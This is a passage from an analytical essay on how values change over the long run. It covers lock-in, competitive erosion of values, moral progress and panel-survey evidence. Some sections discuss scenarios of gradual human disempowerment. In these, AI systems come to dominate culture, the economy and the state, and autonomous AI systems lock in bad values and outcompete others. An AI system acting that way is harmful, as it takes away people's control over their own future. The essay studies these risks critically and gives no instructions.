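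Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, doubts that groups will ever become immortal in the sense of never changing or decaying. He thinks civilisation has never had much central control over cultural values, and that aligned AI need not change this. He expects some forms of lock-in but considers radical forms unlikely. He also worries that people who deliberately aimed for lock-in would hold back innovation and let institutions decay.

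Finnveden and colleagues could answer that past groups consisted of people, who age and disagree, while an institution can reset its AI systems to an earlier state. That answers the objection for the values of those who govern, but much less for everyone else's. A regime with loyal AI systems would have little reason to care what most people believed, so popular values could keep drifting while the government's stayed the same. To fix popular values too, the regime would have to design its citizens or control what they learned from one another.

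### Keeping variation and competition

The philosopher Aron Vallinder draws on cultural evolution to argue for keeping variation and competition between values. Models of selection between groups suggest one reason for this. If all powerful actors held the same values, no rival could outdo them by avoiding a mistake they all shared. But competition wouldn't necessarily correct a moral mistake.

MacAskill also wants variety, and his book calls for political experiments, free speech and perhaps international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. But he doesn't trust competition to pick the best values, and expects that without limits the strongest military power would suppress the rest. He would like humanity to spend a long time, possibly centuries, reflecting on what is good before doing anything irreversible. That would require locking in a few institutions to prevent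 a worse lock-in, which he calls the "lock-in paradox".

Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to restrain competition between nations could itself fix values permanently, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this danger. Hanson would rather let competition continue. It might eventually make values converge, but he guesses that central regulators would make them converge much faster.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The founders would have to decide who gets a vote and what counts as reflection. Founders in Britain in 1780 would have given no vote to slaves.

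## The view that competition will wear human values away

If no one gains enough power to fix values in place, rival groups will keep competing. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if this competition continued indefinitely, people could lose most of what they care about without anyone wanting it. Those who gave up a little more of what they cared about would always do slightly better than those who didn't.

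### Why play and consciousness might not last

Optimists point out that evolution has led from bacteria to creatures that make music and fall in love. Bostrom answers that this trend is not guaranteed to continue. In his scenarios, minds run on computers and can copy themselves whenever they can pay for the hardware. Selection among them could therefore be much faster than among people, who take decades to raise a child.

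In a scenario Bostrom calls the mindless outsourcers, these minds buy abilities from specialists, much as a small firm hires an accountant. A mind that did its own arithmetic, and later its own planning, would cost more to run than its rivals. After enough replacements, the result might be a very productive organisation in which nobody experiences anything. That could happen only if intelligence doesn't require consciousness, and nobody knows whether it does. If every mind able to model itself and its surroundings is conscious, competition would preserve consciousness along with intelligence.

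In another scenario the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggests that people may have evolved humour, dancing and art partly as ways of showing off. A sick man can't dance all night, so dancing is good evidence of health and worth the effort. Minds that could inspect one another's records or code could judge each other with less effort, and dancing would then use up time and energy for no benefit. Curiosity might survive because inventors need it, and friendship because it benefits trading partners, but only to the extent that they were economically useful.

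Bostrom's remedy is coordination. He uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. A singleton could change which behavior is rewarded, for example by taxing those who do nothing but multiply. Shopkeepers face a small version of the same problem. Each might like Sundays off, but a shop that closes loses customers to one that opens, so they all open. A law that closes every shop gives them all the day off at little cost to anyone. If the law covered only half the town, customers would go to the other half. Bostrom thinks coordination may have to be global for the same reason. The drawback, which Hanson raised against MacAskill, is that any authority this strong could also lock in its own values.

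Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, calls the general process value erosion. Developers under pressure from rivals tend to cut corners on safety, and he argues that they will also sacrifice any other value that reduces performance. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value erosion* quotes his long-run worry that countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values could multiply and outcompete the rest. Value erosion could therefore lead to lock-in even if no dictator planned it.

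### A one-point difference in growth

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and each has a yearly surplus of 4% of its wealth after upkeep. One group reinvests all of its surplus and grows by 4% a year. The other spends a quarter of its surplus on festivals and grows by 3%. After t years the first group is (1.04/1.03)^t times as rich as the second.

| Years | Share of the group with festivals | Share of the group without | Wealth of the group with festivals (start = 1) |
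|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 27.6% | 72.4% | 19 |
| 300 | 5.2% | 94.8% | about 7,100 |

In terms of the Price equation, the whole change comes from the between-group part, because nobody in either group has changed their mind.

Judged by the last column, the result looks much less like a defeat. If the richer group respects property and the two can trade, the festivals can continue and become thousands of times grander. But the poorer group is in trouble if the richer group can take its land by force or bid up the price of things in fixed supply. Growth at these rates also can't continue for long in a finite world. Once people own and use all the available land and energy, one group can gain more only at another's expense.

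The result also depends on how much the value costs. If festivals slowed a group's annual growth by only a hundredth of a percentage point, that group would still own 49.3% of the wealth after 300 years. Some values save at least as much as they cost. For example, a norm of honest dealing rules out some profitable frauds but saves a good deal of money on security and legal fees.

People can also switch groups. If about one in 200 members of the faster group moved to the other group each year for its festivals, each taking an average share of the wealth, the two groups would stay equal. An attractive value can therefore survive a competitive disadvantage, as long as people can leave and take their property with them. Competition most threatens values that put their holders at a large disadvantage every year and attract few converts.

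### Competing now and spending later

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argues that patient people can avoid this loss by competing as hard as anyone else now and later spending their resources on what they value. If the festival-goers reinvested everything for 300 years, they would keep half the total wealth and have 18 times as much as if they had celebrated all along.

Shulman applies the argument to two civilisations settling the universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Both send out self-replicating probes, which have to carry enormous amounts of data. Instructions to create happy lives once the expansion is over might add only a billionth to that data and slow the probes by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would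 be about a hundredth of a light year behind, and chance differences in the distances between stars would affect their progress far more than that.

Even this handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless race, but the number of galaxies to claim is limited because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant ones out of reach. Once the probes had claimed those within reach, the Eudaimonians could turn to making people happy. Shulman also expects error-correcting codes to keep the probes' instructions intact, so that Eudaimonian probes wouldn't evolve into Locusts on the way.

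A reader objected that the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience. This is a good answer for probes, but it does little for people who hope to pass on their own culture, because children learn from what their elders do. If people postponed their festivals for 300 years, generation after generation would grow up without seeing one, and their descendants might no longer want to celebrate when they were finally able to.

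The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption. It says that people can copy any strategy that works for those with other values. The assumption fails for values that people can't postpone, since nobody can neglect the sick for a century and help them afterwards. It also fails if a value forbids the winning strategy. People who refuse to lie or to enslave others can't copy a rival who does both. People who want to protect human bodies also have to supply air and food, which a rival made of machines doesn't need.

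Locusts might burn a whole solar system to reach the next one slightly sooner, and Eudaimonians who copied them would destroy what they wanted. Shulman thinks the advantage of arriving sooner shrinks as unclaimed space runs out, and that interstellar distances would make settled systems hard to attack. If he is wrong about the difficulty of attack, it might never be safe to stop competing, because whoever disarmed first could lose everything.

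A treaty would help when two groups both want to use the galaxies for something, because they can agree not to waste them in a race. Locusts would have no reason to sign, because they want to race. A singleton would have to stop anyone from creating locusts, or keep them from growing.

### Culture that no longer depends on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence over culture, the economy and the state without any AI system seizing power. Every story, song and creed has always depended on people to write, perform, remember and repeat it. This has not made culture benign, but it has limited how harmful culture can become, because a creed that repels or kills all its followers stops spreading. If AI systems write the stories, choose which ones people see and learn from one another's output, a story can spread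 without doing people any good.

For example, in the model of preferring one value to another, suppose that people are 10% less willing to copy a harmful habit than its alternative, while AI systems are 10% more willing to pass it on because it holds people's attention. A rare habit then becomes about 4% rarer each round if AI systems do 30% of the passing on, and about 4% more common if they do 70%. It starts to spread once they do more than half of it, even though people like the habit no better than before.

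Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the economy and the state, since firms have needed workers and governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers. *Position*, the version of their paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that decision-makers who resist replacing people with more competitive machines will eventually lose out to those who don't.

Trouble in one area also makes it harder to fix the others. People without wages have less money to spend on the culture they like or to give to political campaigns. A government that depends on taxes from AI firms has a reason not to restrain them. And if the stories people grow up with make it seem natural to leave decisions to AI, fewer of them will ask the government to act. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and governments, which will deploy most AI systems, serve people less faithfully than they appear to,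 so an AI system could do exactly what its owner wanted and still contribute to the problem.

Later papers give culture a larger role. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats it as the point where disempowerment begins, because the values people use to govern the economy and the state come from their culture. In its account, bad culture leads to bad politics, which leads to weak regulation and faster adoption of AI, which makes culture worse. As evidence, it claims that social media recommendations have already radicalised politics, shifted elections and reduced trust within a decade. The only work it cites for this is from 2014, too early to have measured most of these effects.

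*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which people go on making art and arguing about how to live, but recommendation systems that optimise for engagement rarely show anyone the work that supports human welfare. Nobody bans this work, but societies gradually stop being able to see what they are losing, and governments, which have become just as short-sighted, don't correct the problem. The paper offers no measurements to support this scenario, but it does show that the argument that competition will wear human values away depends on people failing to notice the loss in time.

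### Would people notice and resist?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would notice if AI-made culture were harming them. AI systems may supply most culture, but people will dominate demand if they still have much more money than AI systems. The essay accepts that AI can exploit psychological weaknesses, and cites TikTok as an existing example. But people who fall for it will visibly do badly and lose status, while people who choose culture that helps them flourish will gain influence, so prestige bias would in effect work in humanity's favour.

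That seems plausible for harms that show quickly. Someone who watches videos all night may lose his job, and his friends will see why. But someone who gradually replaces his friends with an AI companion may look successful for decades, and others may copy him. The essay also expects AI to concentrate economic power among fewer people. If it does, the demand that keeps culture friendly would come mostly from the very rich, whose preferences may not be good for everyone else.

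The essay adds that a gradual danger leaves time to understand it and respond, with help from AI if AI isn't severely misaligned, whereas in a takeover it may be too late to act by the time the danger is obvious. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that as the problem grows, people lose the economic and political influence they need to respond to it. If they wait until most of that influence is gone, they will understand the problem better but be able to do less about it.

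In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although conflict has accompanied most large changes in history. Expectations can also change what happens, as when a rumour that a bank is failing makes it fail because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to push them aside may organise against it well before it can do so. Jedlička therefore expects the path to branch or even reverse.

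Jedlička is right that the scenarios leave out opposition, but opposition has to overcome the competitive pressure they describe. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who argues in *War and Technology* (2016) that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Weapons fit this metaphor awkwardly, because states have often adopted them for fear that their enemies would do so first. A country that alone kept people in charge of its economy and media might fall behind. To succeed, resistance would have to spread to the main competitors or make the countries that resisted stronger.

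A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a LessWrong post, proposes something of the second kind. People and AI systems could join a secure arrangement that gives more resources to those who cooperate, so that its members outperform everyone outside it. This would need no world government, but cooperation would have to be more productive than ruthlessness, which is in doubt. The commenter doesn't consider gradual disempowerment an existential threat by itself. His standard is low, since he thinks humanity would technically fulfil its potential even if a random billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone who disagreed with him.

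### Why Hanson counts the same selection as a remedy

Hanson has described a world much like the one Bostrom fears. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy of emulated human minds, most of whom work nearly all the time for subsistence wages. Yet he also wants AI cultures to compete freely, as a remedy for maladaptive drift.

Hanson and Bostrom largely agree about what selection does, but they compare it with different alternatives. Bostrom compares a world of unlimited competition with one in which people protect what they enjoy. Hanson doubts that a protected culture would last. If the festival-goers had no rivals but their customs drifted so that their wealth shrank by 1% a year, they would have about 5% of it left after 300 years. Hanson thinks a value that prevents its holders from sustaining themselves will disappear with or without competition, and that competition at least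 leaves a civilisation that works.

But selection removes a harmless pleasure as readily as a ruinous custom if both reduce growth equally. It also favours whatever outgrows its rivals, which is a much higher standard than survival. The festival-goers who grew by 3% a year could have lasted as long as there was room to grow, and they lost ground only because another group grew by 4%. A society worried about decline could therefore correct the customs that make it shrink and keep the pleasures that only slow its growth, provided it could restrain faster-growing rivals or defend itself against them.

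Futarchy would allow this, since the community could include leisure among its goals. Hanson's proposal for AI wouldn't, because markets would decide which AI cultures grew. If those cultures also came to produce most of what people read and watch, the proposal would bring about the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

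## The view that values change for reasons, and whether they should persist

A new source of energy, weak selection, a dictator or a ruthless competitor could each change people's values without giving anyone a good reason to change them. But someone who thinks slavery is wrong will usually say that she understands something about it that earlier generations missed. If she is right, some changes in values correct earlier mistakes.

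### Moral change as learning

The philosopher Peter Singer described how such learning might work in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). People evolved to care about their relatives and those who return favours. But they also have to defend their conduct to the rest of their group, and they can't do that by saying it suits them. They therefore appeal to reasons that would apply to anyone in the same position. They then find it hard to explain why those reasons shouldn't also cover people outside the group or, in Singer's view, members of other species. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it can carry people further than they meant to go.

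Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) treats ethics as a social technology rather than a set of existing truths that people discovered. He thinks small bands began to develop it tens of thousands of years ago because their members' limited concern for one another kept causing conflict. On his view, a new rule is progress if it deals with such problems better than the old one, and people can learn by finding out that a rule leaves some of them badly off.

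Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell add in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that inclusive morality needs safe conditions. They think people evolved to limit their concern to their own group when they see signs of disease, scarcity or hostile outsiders, and to extend it more widely when they feel safe. A politician who persuades voters that foreigners carry disease can therefore reverse moral progress even when there is no real danger. This resembles Inglehart and Welzel's theory of security but gives reasoning a larger role, because safety makes people willing to listen to arguments for including outsiders but doesn't replace those arguments.

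Michael Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Sceptics say that people got their moral beliefs from genes and culture, through processes unsuited to finding such truths. Huemer answers that the sceptics can't explain why values have become more liberal over history. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, he lists war, slavery, women's suffrage, torture and colonisation among the issues on which attitudes have become more liberal, and struggles to think of any that went the other way. He concludes that liberalism is objectively correct and that people are gradually recognising this.

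### The same trend without moral truth

Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the historical record makes better sense if there are no moral truths independent of human minds. Several ordinary causes could produce a liberal trend. Most people have a self-interested reason to support rules that protect them from masters, kings and torturers. Richer states also get better at suppressing violence.

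Countries and churches also change their values by copying more successful ones or yielding to pressure from more powerful ones. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon church, which once treated polygamy as a defining practice. After intense pressure from the US government, the church's president announced a divine revelation against plural marriage in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Britain also pressed many countries to abolish slavery, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. If countries influence one another this much, a worldwide trend supports Huemer's view far less than separate discoveries in each country would.

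MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people who grew up with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. Exceptions are easy to overlook. Factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, might also see the move to smaller families as an enormous loss. If American fertility had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have over a billion people.

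Wealth, self-interest and imitation can explain a general liberal trend without any moral discovery, but they less easily explain why opinion in one country moves quickly on some issues and slowly on others.

### Do better-supported positions gain ground?

Eriksson and Strimling (2015) proposed an explanation for changes in public opinion, based on which arguments people accept, in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*. In the United States, both liberals and conservatives care about harm and fairness, while arguments from purity, authority or loyalty appeal mainly to conservatives. Suppose one side of an issue has the better arguments from fairness and the other has the better arguments from purity. Liberals will move towards the fairness side, because arguments from purity don't sway them. Conservatives who talked only to each other would stay where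 they were on average, since they respond to both kinds of argument. But they also talk to liberals, who increasingly argue for the fairness side, so conservatives move the same way, but later.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues tested this in a 2019 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, using 44 years of American survey answers on 74 moral issues. They measured how well arguments about harm and fairness supported each side of an issue, then compared this with the direction and speed of opinion change. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) describes a later version of the measure, which also counts violence and liberty. Raters tick which of these four kinds of argument could justify each side. If a rater ticks harm and fairness for "yes" but only liberty for "no", then "yes" has an advantage of 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The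 average over all raters is the position's "argument advantage". Scores from liberal and conservative raters correlated at 0.92, so raters weren't simply crediting their own side with better arguments.

In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) report that net support from arguments about harm and fairness explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed. Support from other kinds of argument explained little. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says that opinion on same-sex marriage changed fast because the case for it is based on fairness and the case against it on authority and purity, while opinion on euthanasia has moved more slowly because there are powerful arguments on both sides.

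Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found the same pattern in a different American survey covering 27 issues. The correlation between argument advantage and opinion change was 0.61, equivalent to about 37% of the variation. They also cite a study that found the pattern in Britain. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.79 for 35 policies. One was removing books about homosexuality from libraries, which 40% of Americans supported in 1974 and 14% in 2018. But these figures come from the General Social Survey, as did the 2019 study's data, so they aren't independent confirmation.

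In all these comparisons, the raters judged the arguments after most of the change had happened. They had heard the winning side's case for years, which may have made its arguments easier to recognise. Forecasts are a better test because they avoid this problem. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) made its predictions before the next survey results came out. On the 60 issues that could be checked, the predictions got the direction right 68% of the time and explained 13% of the variation in how much opinion changed. They were better than predicting no change, but no more accurate overall than extending past trends.

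The pandemic moved the survey online, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The protests after George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol also seem to have shifted opinion on police violence and on free speech for people who advocate a military coup. When Strimling and colleagues excluded 14 issues connected to these events, their forecasts were right about the direction of change 76% of the time and explained 39% of the variation, but they hadn't planned this exclusion in advance.

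Jansson and Strimling tested the proposed mechanism more directly by asking 375 people for their opinions on nine issues before and after they read short arguments. One argument for banning pornography was that the business exploits women, and another was that pornography is indecent and promotes sin. The results supported the idea that arguments about harm and fairness can persuade everyone, while those about purity, authority and loyalty persuade only conservatives.

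If arguments change values, people who argue more should also have changed their views more. Liberals who often discussed politics had changed more than liberals who rarely did, and the gap was larger on issues where one side had a bigger argument advantage. Among conservatives, there was little consistent difference between the two groups. Liberals who often discuss politics may differ from other liberals in other ways, but an explanation based only on wealth wouldn't predict this pattern.

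### What the surveys can't show about truth

These studies are evidence against the idea that moral opinion drifts at random. They support the view that values change for reasons, in the limited sense that people respond to arguments and some positions have more widely accepted arguments supporting them.

These findings don't show that the winning positions are true. In the 2015 model, opinion moves towards the narrower set of values, whatever those values are. If a large sect in some country cared only about purity, while everyone else cared about purity and fairness, then by the same reasoning the whole country would move towards the positions that purity supports. The model therefore attributes the liberal trend to which arguments people refuse to listen to. Huemer could reply that liberals stopped listening to arguments from purity because those arguments are bad, but the surveys don't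 test that.

Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues suggest that rising prosperity after industrialisation may have started the process by modernising people's moral values. If so, explanations based on wealth and on reasons are compatible. Wealth would affect which kinds of reasons people accept, and argument would then change their opinions one issue at a time.

The evidence fits Kitcher's account more easily than Huemer's, because Kitcher's requires only that people use complaints about harm and unfairness to improve their rules. But this kind of learning works badly for those who can't complain. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that mistreated groups won many past reforms by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do any of these things, and people kill about 200 million of them a day.

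### Why AI advice may not bring agreement

If people have been learning about morality, better advisers should help them learn faster. AI could correct factual and logical errors, which cause a lot of moral disagreement, and could show people arguments they would never have thought of. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but still doubt that most people would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it.

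They think today's agreement is shallow. Almost everyone values health, partly because it helps with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support building hospitals. With much more advanced technology, the first person might want to fill the world with minds that are in constant bliss but have almost no preferences, and the second might see little value in those minds. More reflection could also make people disagree more, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

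People also choose their advisers. Politicians tend to appoint advisers who share their outlook, then ask them how to put it into practice. A believer could ask an AI system to reason within his religion and never question it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that if people could consult a version of themselves who had reflected for millions of years, many would see it as an unwelcome alien and ignore its advice. Explaining the reasons for the advice might not help much. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

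Even if moral truths exist, that wouldn't guarantee agreement either. The truth might be so strange or demanding that people would choose not to learn it, or would learn it and not act on it. If there are no such truths, people who start from different intuitions may never come to agree. Even two people who both became utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had.

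Great wealth might make people more generous, since they would run out of things to buy for themselves. But today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Very rich people could also keep finding selfish uses for money, such as making thousands of happy copies of themselves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. A group that wanted ordinary happy societies could have the Milky Way, while a group that wanted as much wellbeing as possible could have the other galaxies. Both would get most of what they wanted without changing their minds. Trade would require power to be spread widely enough that people with many different moral views had a share. It could also go badly wrong if one group extorted concessions by threatening to do what another most hated, such as torturing animals.

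Their pessimism about agreement depends on a very high standard. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a future nearly as good as possible, and they assume that very few futures qualify. A lower standard, such as the survival of care, fairness and honesty, requires much less agreement. The American studies suggest that liberals and conservatives already agree to some extent, since both accept arguments about harm and fairness.

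### Whose standard decides whether a change is a loss?

Almost any large change in values will look like a loss by present standards, but the people who hold the new values will probably consider it an improvement. A useful test of whether a change is legitimate shouldn't simply favour the values of whoever applies it.

One test is whether present people would endorse the change after careful reflection. This allows for correction, because someone whose prejudice depends on a false belief would drop it once she learned the facts. But MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. After countless years of reflection, you might no longer be able to justify caring more about your partner than about a stranger. A world in which nobody favoured their own spouse or children could then pass the test, although hardly anyone today would want to live in it. The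 result also depends on how people reflect, such as how much weight they give to intuitions compared with simple principles.

Another test is whether the change came about by a fair process, such as open argument and free choice without force or deception. This test doesn't require guessing where endless reflection would lead. But the spread of abolition under British pressure and of democracy after the Second World War would fail it, although most people now welcome both. A defender could reply that the old arrangements were even less fair, because slaves had no say under them.

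The opposite failure is harder to answer. Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan warn in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) that when people with bad values negotiate common standards, they may end up endorsing those values. If everyone in a village, daughters included, believes that women shouldn't inherit land, the villagers could discuss the rule freely and politely and still keep it.

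A third test is whether future people endorse the values they end up with. This gives weight to the views of the people who will have to live by those values, but it fails if someone can manufacture the endorsement. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine digital minds whose makers design them to enjoy servitude and never complain. These minds would sincerely approve of their situation, and so would citizens whom a dictator had designed to support him. The test would accept the values of both groups, so it rules out very little.

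The fair-process test seems the most useful in practice because people can apply it while a change is happening. It should also require that everyone affected can object and that later generations can reverse the decision. The makers of the digital servants would fail this amended test because they removed the servants' ability to object. The village might pass, but its daughters could still change the rule if they later heard of other ways to live. The test still doesn't settle when it is right to use force to end a serious wrong.

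### How much change to accept from digital minds

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that people should accept changes in digital minds' values in "styles and degrees roughly similar to what bio-humans would have done" if digital minds had never existed. On his view, anyone who would accept 300 years' worth of change in their descendants' values should accept the same amount in digital minds, even if it took only ten years. He adds that controls strict enough to prevent such change could amount to slavery, and that a revolt against them could turn out badly for people.

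This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who doesn't mind strange distant descendants but is horrified by strange machines. However, speed makes a practical difference, because many people alive today would have to live among the digital minds of ten years from now, possibly with much less power, whereas none will have to live among their descendants of 300 years from now.

It also matters whether the successors have experiences. Biological descendants with unfamiliar values would still enjoy their lives and suffer when things went wrong. Digital minds might experience nothing, like Bostrom's mindless outsourcers, though detailed copies of human brains seem more likely to be conscious than other kinds of AI. If digital minds experienced nothing, their civilisation would not be good for any of them, even if they kept every human value. This objection does not affect Hanson's claim about digital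 minds that are conscious.

The way values change is a more serious problem for Hanson. Children share their parents' basic psychology and can argue with them as they grow up, but a company could train an AI system to have whatever values it chose, and markets would then keep the versions that earned the most. Hanson's claim covers only changes similar in style to those people would have made. Yet he hopes that stronger selection will let digital minds escape cultural drift. He could reply that people faced selection just as harsh a few centuries ago. But he can't easily claim both that digital minds would change much as people would have and that they would avoid what he thinks is wrong with how people are changing.

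Others disagree with Hanson about whether the successors should resemble humans at all. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI might seem empty of what people care about even if it involved a lot of moral reflection and nothing offensive. Supporters of this view would reject Hanson's comparison with descendants. The thread also describes an opposing "worthy successor" view, which it associates with Dan Faggella, on which a great future has to be radically different from humanity today. Supporters of that view might think Hanson allows too little change.

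Applying the same tests to value changes in humans and digital minds is easier to defend than accepting the same amount of change in both. Parents might accept almost any values their daughter had reached by thinking for herself, but object if a cult had drilled the same values into her. They could judge digital minds the same way, by asking whether those minds had been free to question what their makers taught them.

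## How fast values change, and whether people or generations do the changing

Good arguments can change a society's values quickly only if adults are willing to reconsider. If people keep the values of their youth, a new value spreads only as younger people replace the older ones who reject it. Suppose that everyone who comes of age from now on holds a new value, no older person adopts it, and adult life lasts 60 years. If the same number of people come of age each year, half of all adults will hold the value after 30 years. If adult life lasted 600 years, this would take 300 years. AI systems that stayed in use with their original values would slow change in the same way, and MacAskill's immortal rulers are the extreme case.

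Longer lives wouldn't slow every kind of change. If each generation's values kept going a little further than the last's, the population's average would eventually change as fast as before, though it would lag further behind the young. And if adults do revise their views, a new value could spread through a long-lived population within a few years.

### Age, period and cohort

Most surveys question different people each time. They can't fully separate the effects of age, period and cohort, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth. Here are three results from an imaginary survey:

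| Survey year | Age | Year of birth | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 30 | 1970 | 50% |
| 2000 | 50 | 1950 | 40% |
| 2020 | 50 | 1970 | 50% |

One possible explanation is that nobody ever changes their mind, and approval is half a percentage point higher for each later year of birth. Another is that year of birth makes no difference, and approval falls by half a point with each year of age while changing times raise it by half a point a year for everyone. Both explanations fit all three lines exactly. More surveys of this kind wouldn't help us choose between them, because both predict the same results, such as 60% approval among 30-year-olds in 2020. But if medicine stopped people from ageing, those alive would keep their present views under the first explanation, while their approval would start to rise under the second.

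Real surveys raise the same difficulty. In 2006, young Americans were much more likely than the middle-aged to identify as Democrats. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) points out that this could be a lasting difference between generations, or voters might start out as Democrats, move towards the Republicans in middle age and later move back. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that, when participants joined the study, older people gave more weight to self-direction and less to excitement than younger people did, while benevolence showed no clear difference by age. These comparisons are between people born at different times, so they don't show whether ageing or upbringing caused the differences.

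Researchers have to add an assumption to separate age, period and cohort effects. *Not Your Mama's Ideology (But Close)*, which covers post-communist Europe from 2004 to 2023, assumes that ageing by itself doesn't make people's political beliefs more consistent with one another. Downey must also rely on some such assumption to separate cohort and period effects in the American data on premarital sex.

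### Following the same people

A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so it can at least show whether individuals change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used panels from the General Social Survey that interviewed American adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They tested two models on 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour, from views on abortion to churchgoing:

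active updating: y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

Here y(t) is a person's answer in interview t, and v(t) is whatever influences her at the time, including mistakes in answering. In the first model, each influence shifts the starting point for her next answer, so its effect lasts. In the second, her answers return to a settled tendency U.

Kiley and Vaisey compared how well people's first and second answers to the same question predicted their third. They estimated φ, the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. It should be near 1 if people are updating their views, because the second answer would then predict the third better than the first does, and 0.5 if their views are settled, because both answers would predict it equally well. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 of the 183 measures they found no evidence of lasting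 change. They estimated that fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on most measures, and never more than 5% on any measure.

Kiley and Vaisey illustrate this with a question about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews. If all these switches had been temporary, about half of the switchers, or 129 people, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview by chance. 147 did, so Kiley and Vaisey count about 18 lasting changes. This is probably too low, because some of the 129 may also have changed for good. If everyone who really changed repeated the new answer and the rest split evenly, there were about 37 lasting changes, or under 2% of the sample.

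Even such low rates can add up. British approval of premarital sex rose by 36 percentage points in 39 years, or just under one point a year. A few people steadily changing their minds could produce a rise like that, and three interviews over four years might barely detect it. Clery's comparison of generations shows that cohort replacement accounted for most of this rise, but a short panel alone could not have shown that.

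Kiley and Vaisey's method also misses changes that move everyone equally in the same direction. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly corrected this by comparing models with and without a change in the average. They ran 536 tests, treating each question in each panel separately. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of the tests and the active updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. A model with no lasting personal change and no movement in the average fitted acceptably in 83% of the tests.

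Panel surveys that follow the same people for longer show more change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch used panels lasting 3 to 36 years. For 297 of his 428 questions, the best model was one in which each person had their own trend over time. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that these findings are compatible, since most people change a little on most things. They analysed 609 questions from seven panels in five countries and set aside temporary fluctuations. For the median question, personal change during the panel accounted for about 9% of the remaining variance, and differences that existed at the start accounted for the rest. The highest figure was 26%. Views on gender roles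 and civil liberties were among the most stable. In the United States, personal change mattered less among college graduates than among other people on more than 80% of questions, which suggests that college tends to settle people's views.

These percentages measure what accounts for differences between people, not what moves a society's average. Suppose every adult became more approving of something by a fifth of a standard deviation during a panel. Approval could rise from 50% to 58%, yet the shift would account for only about 0.3% of the variance. So personal change could matter much more to a society's direction than one would guess from the 9% figure.

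### Where adults do change their minds

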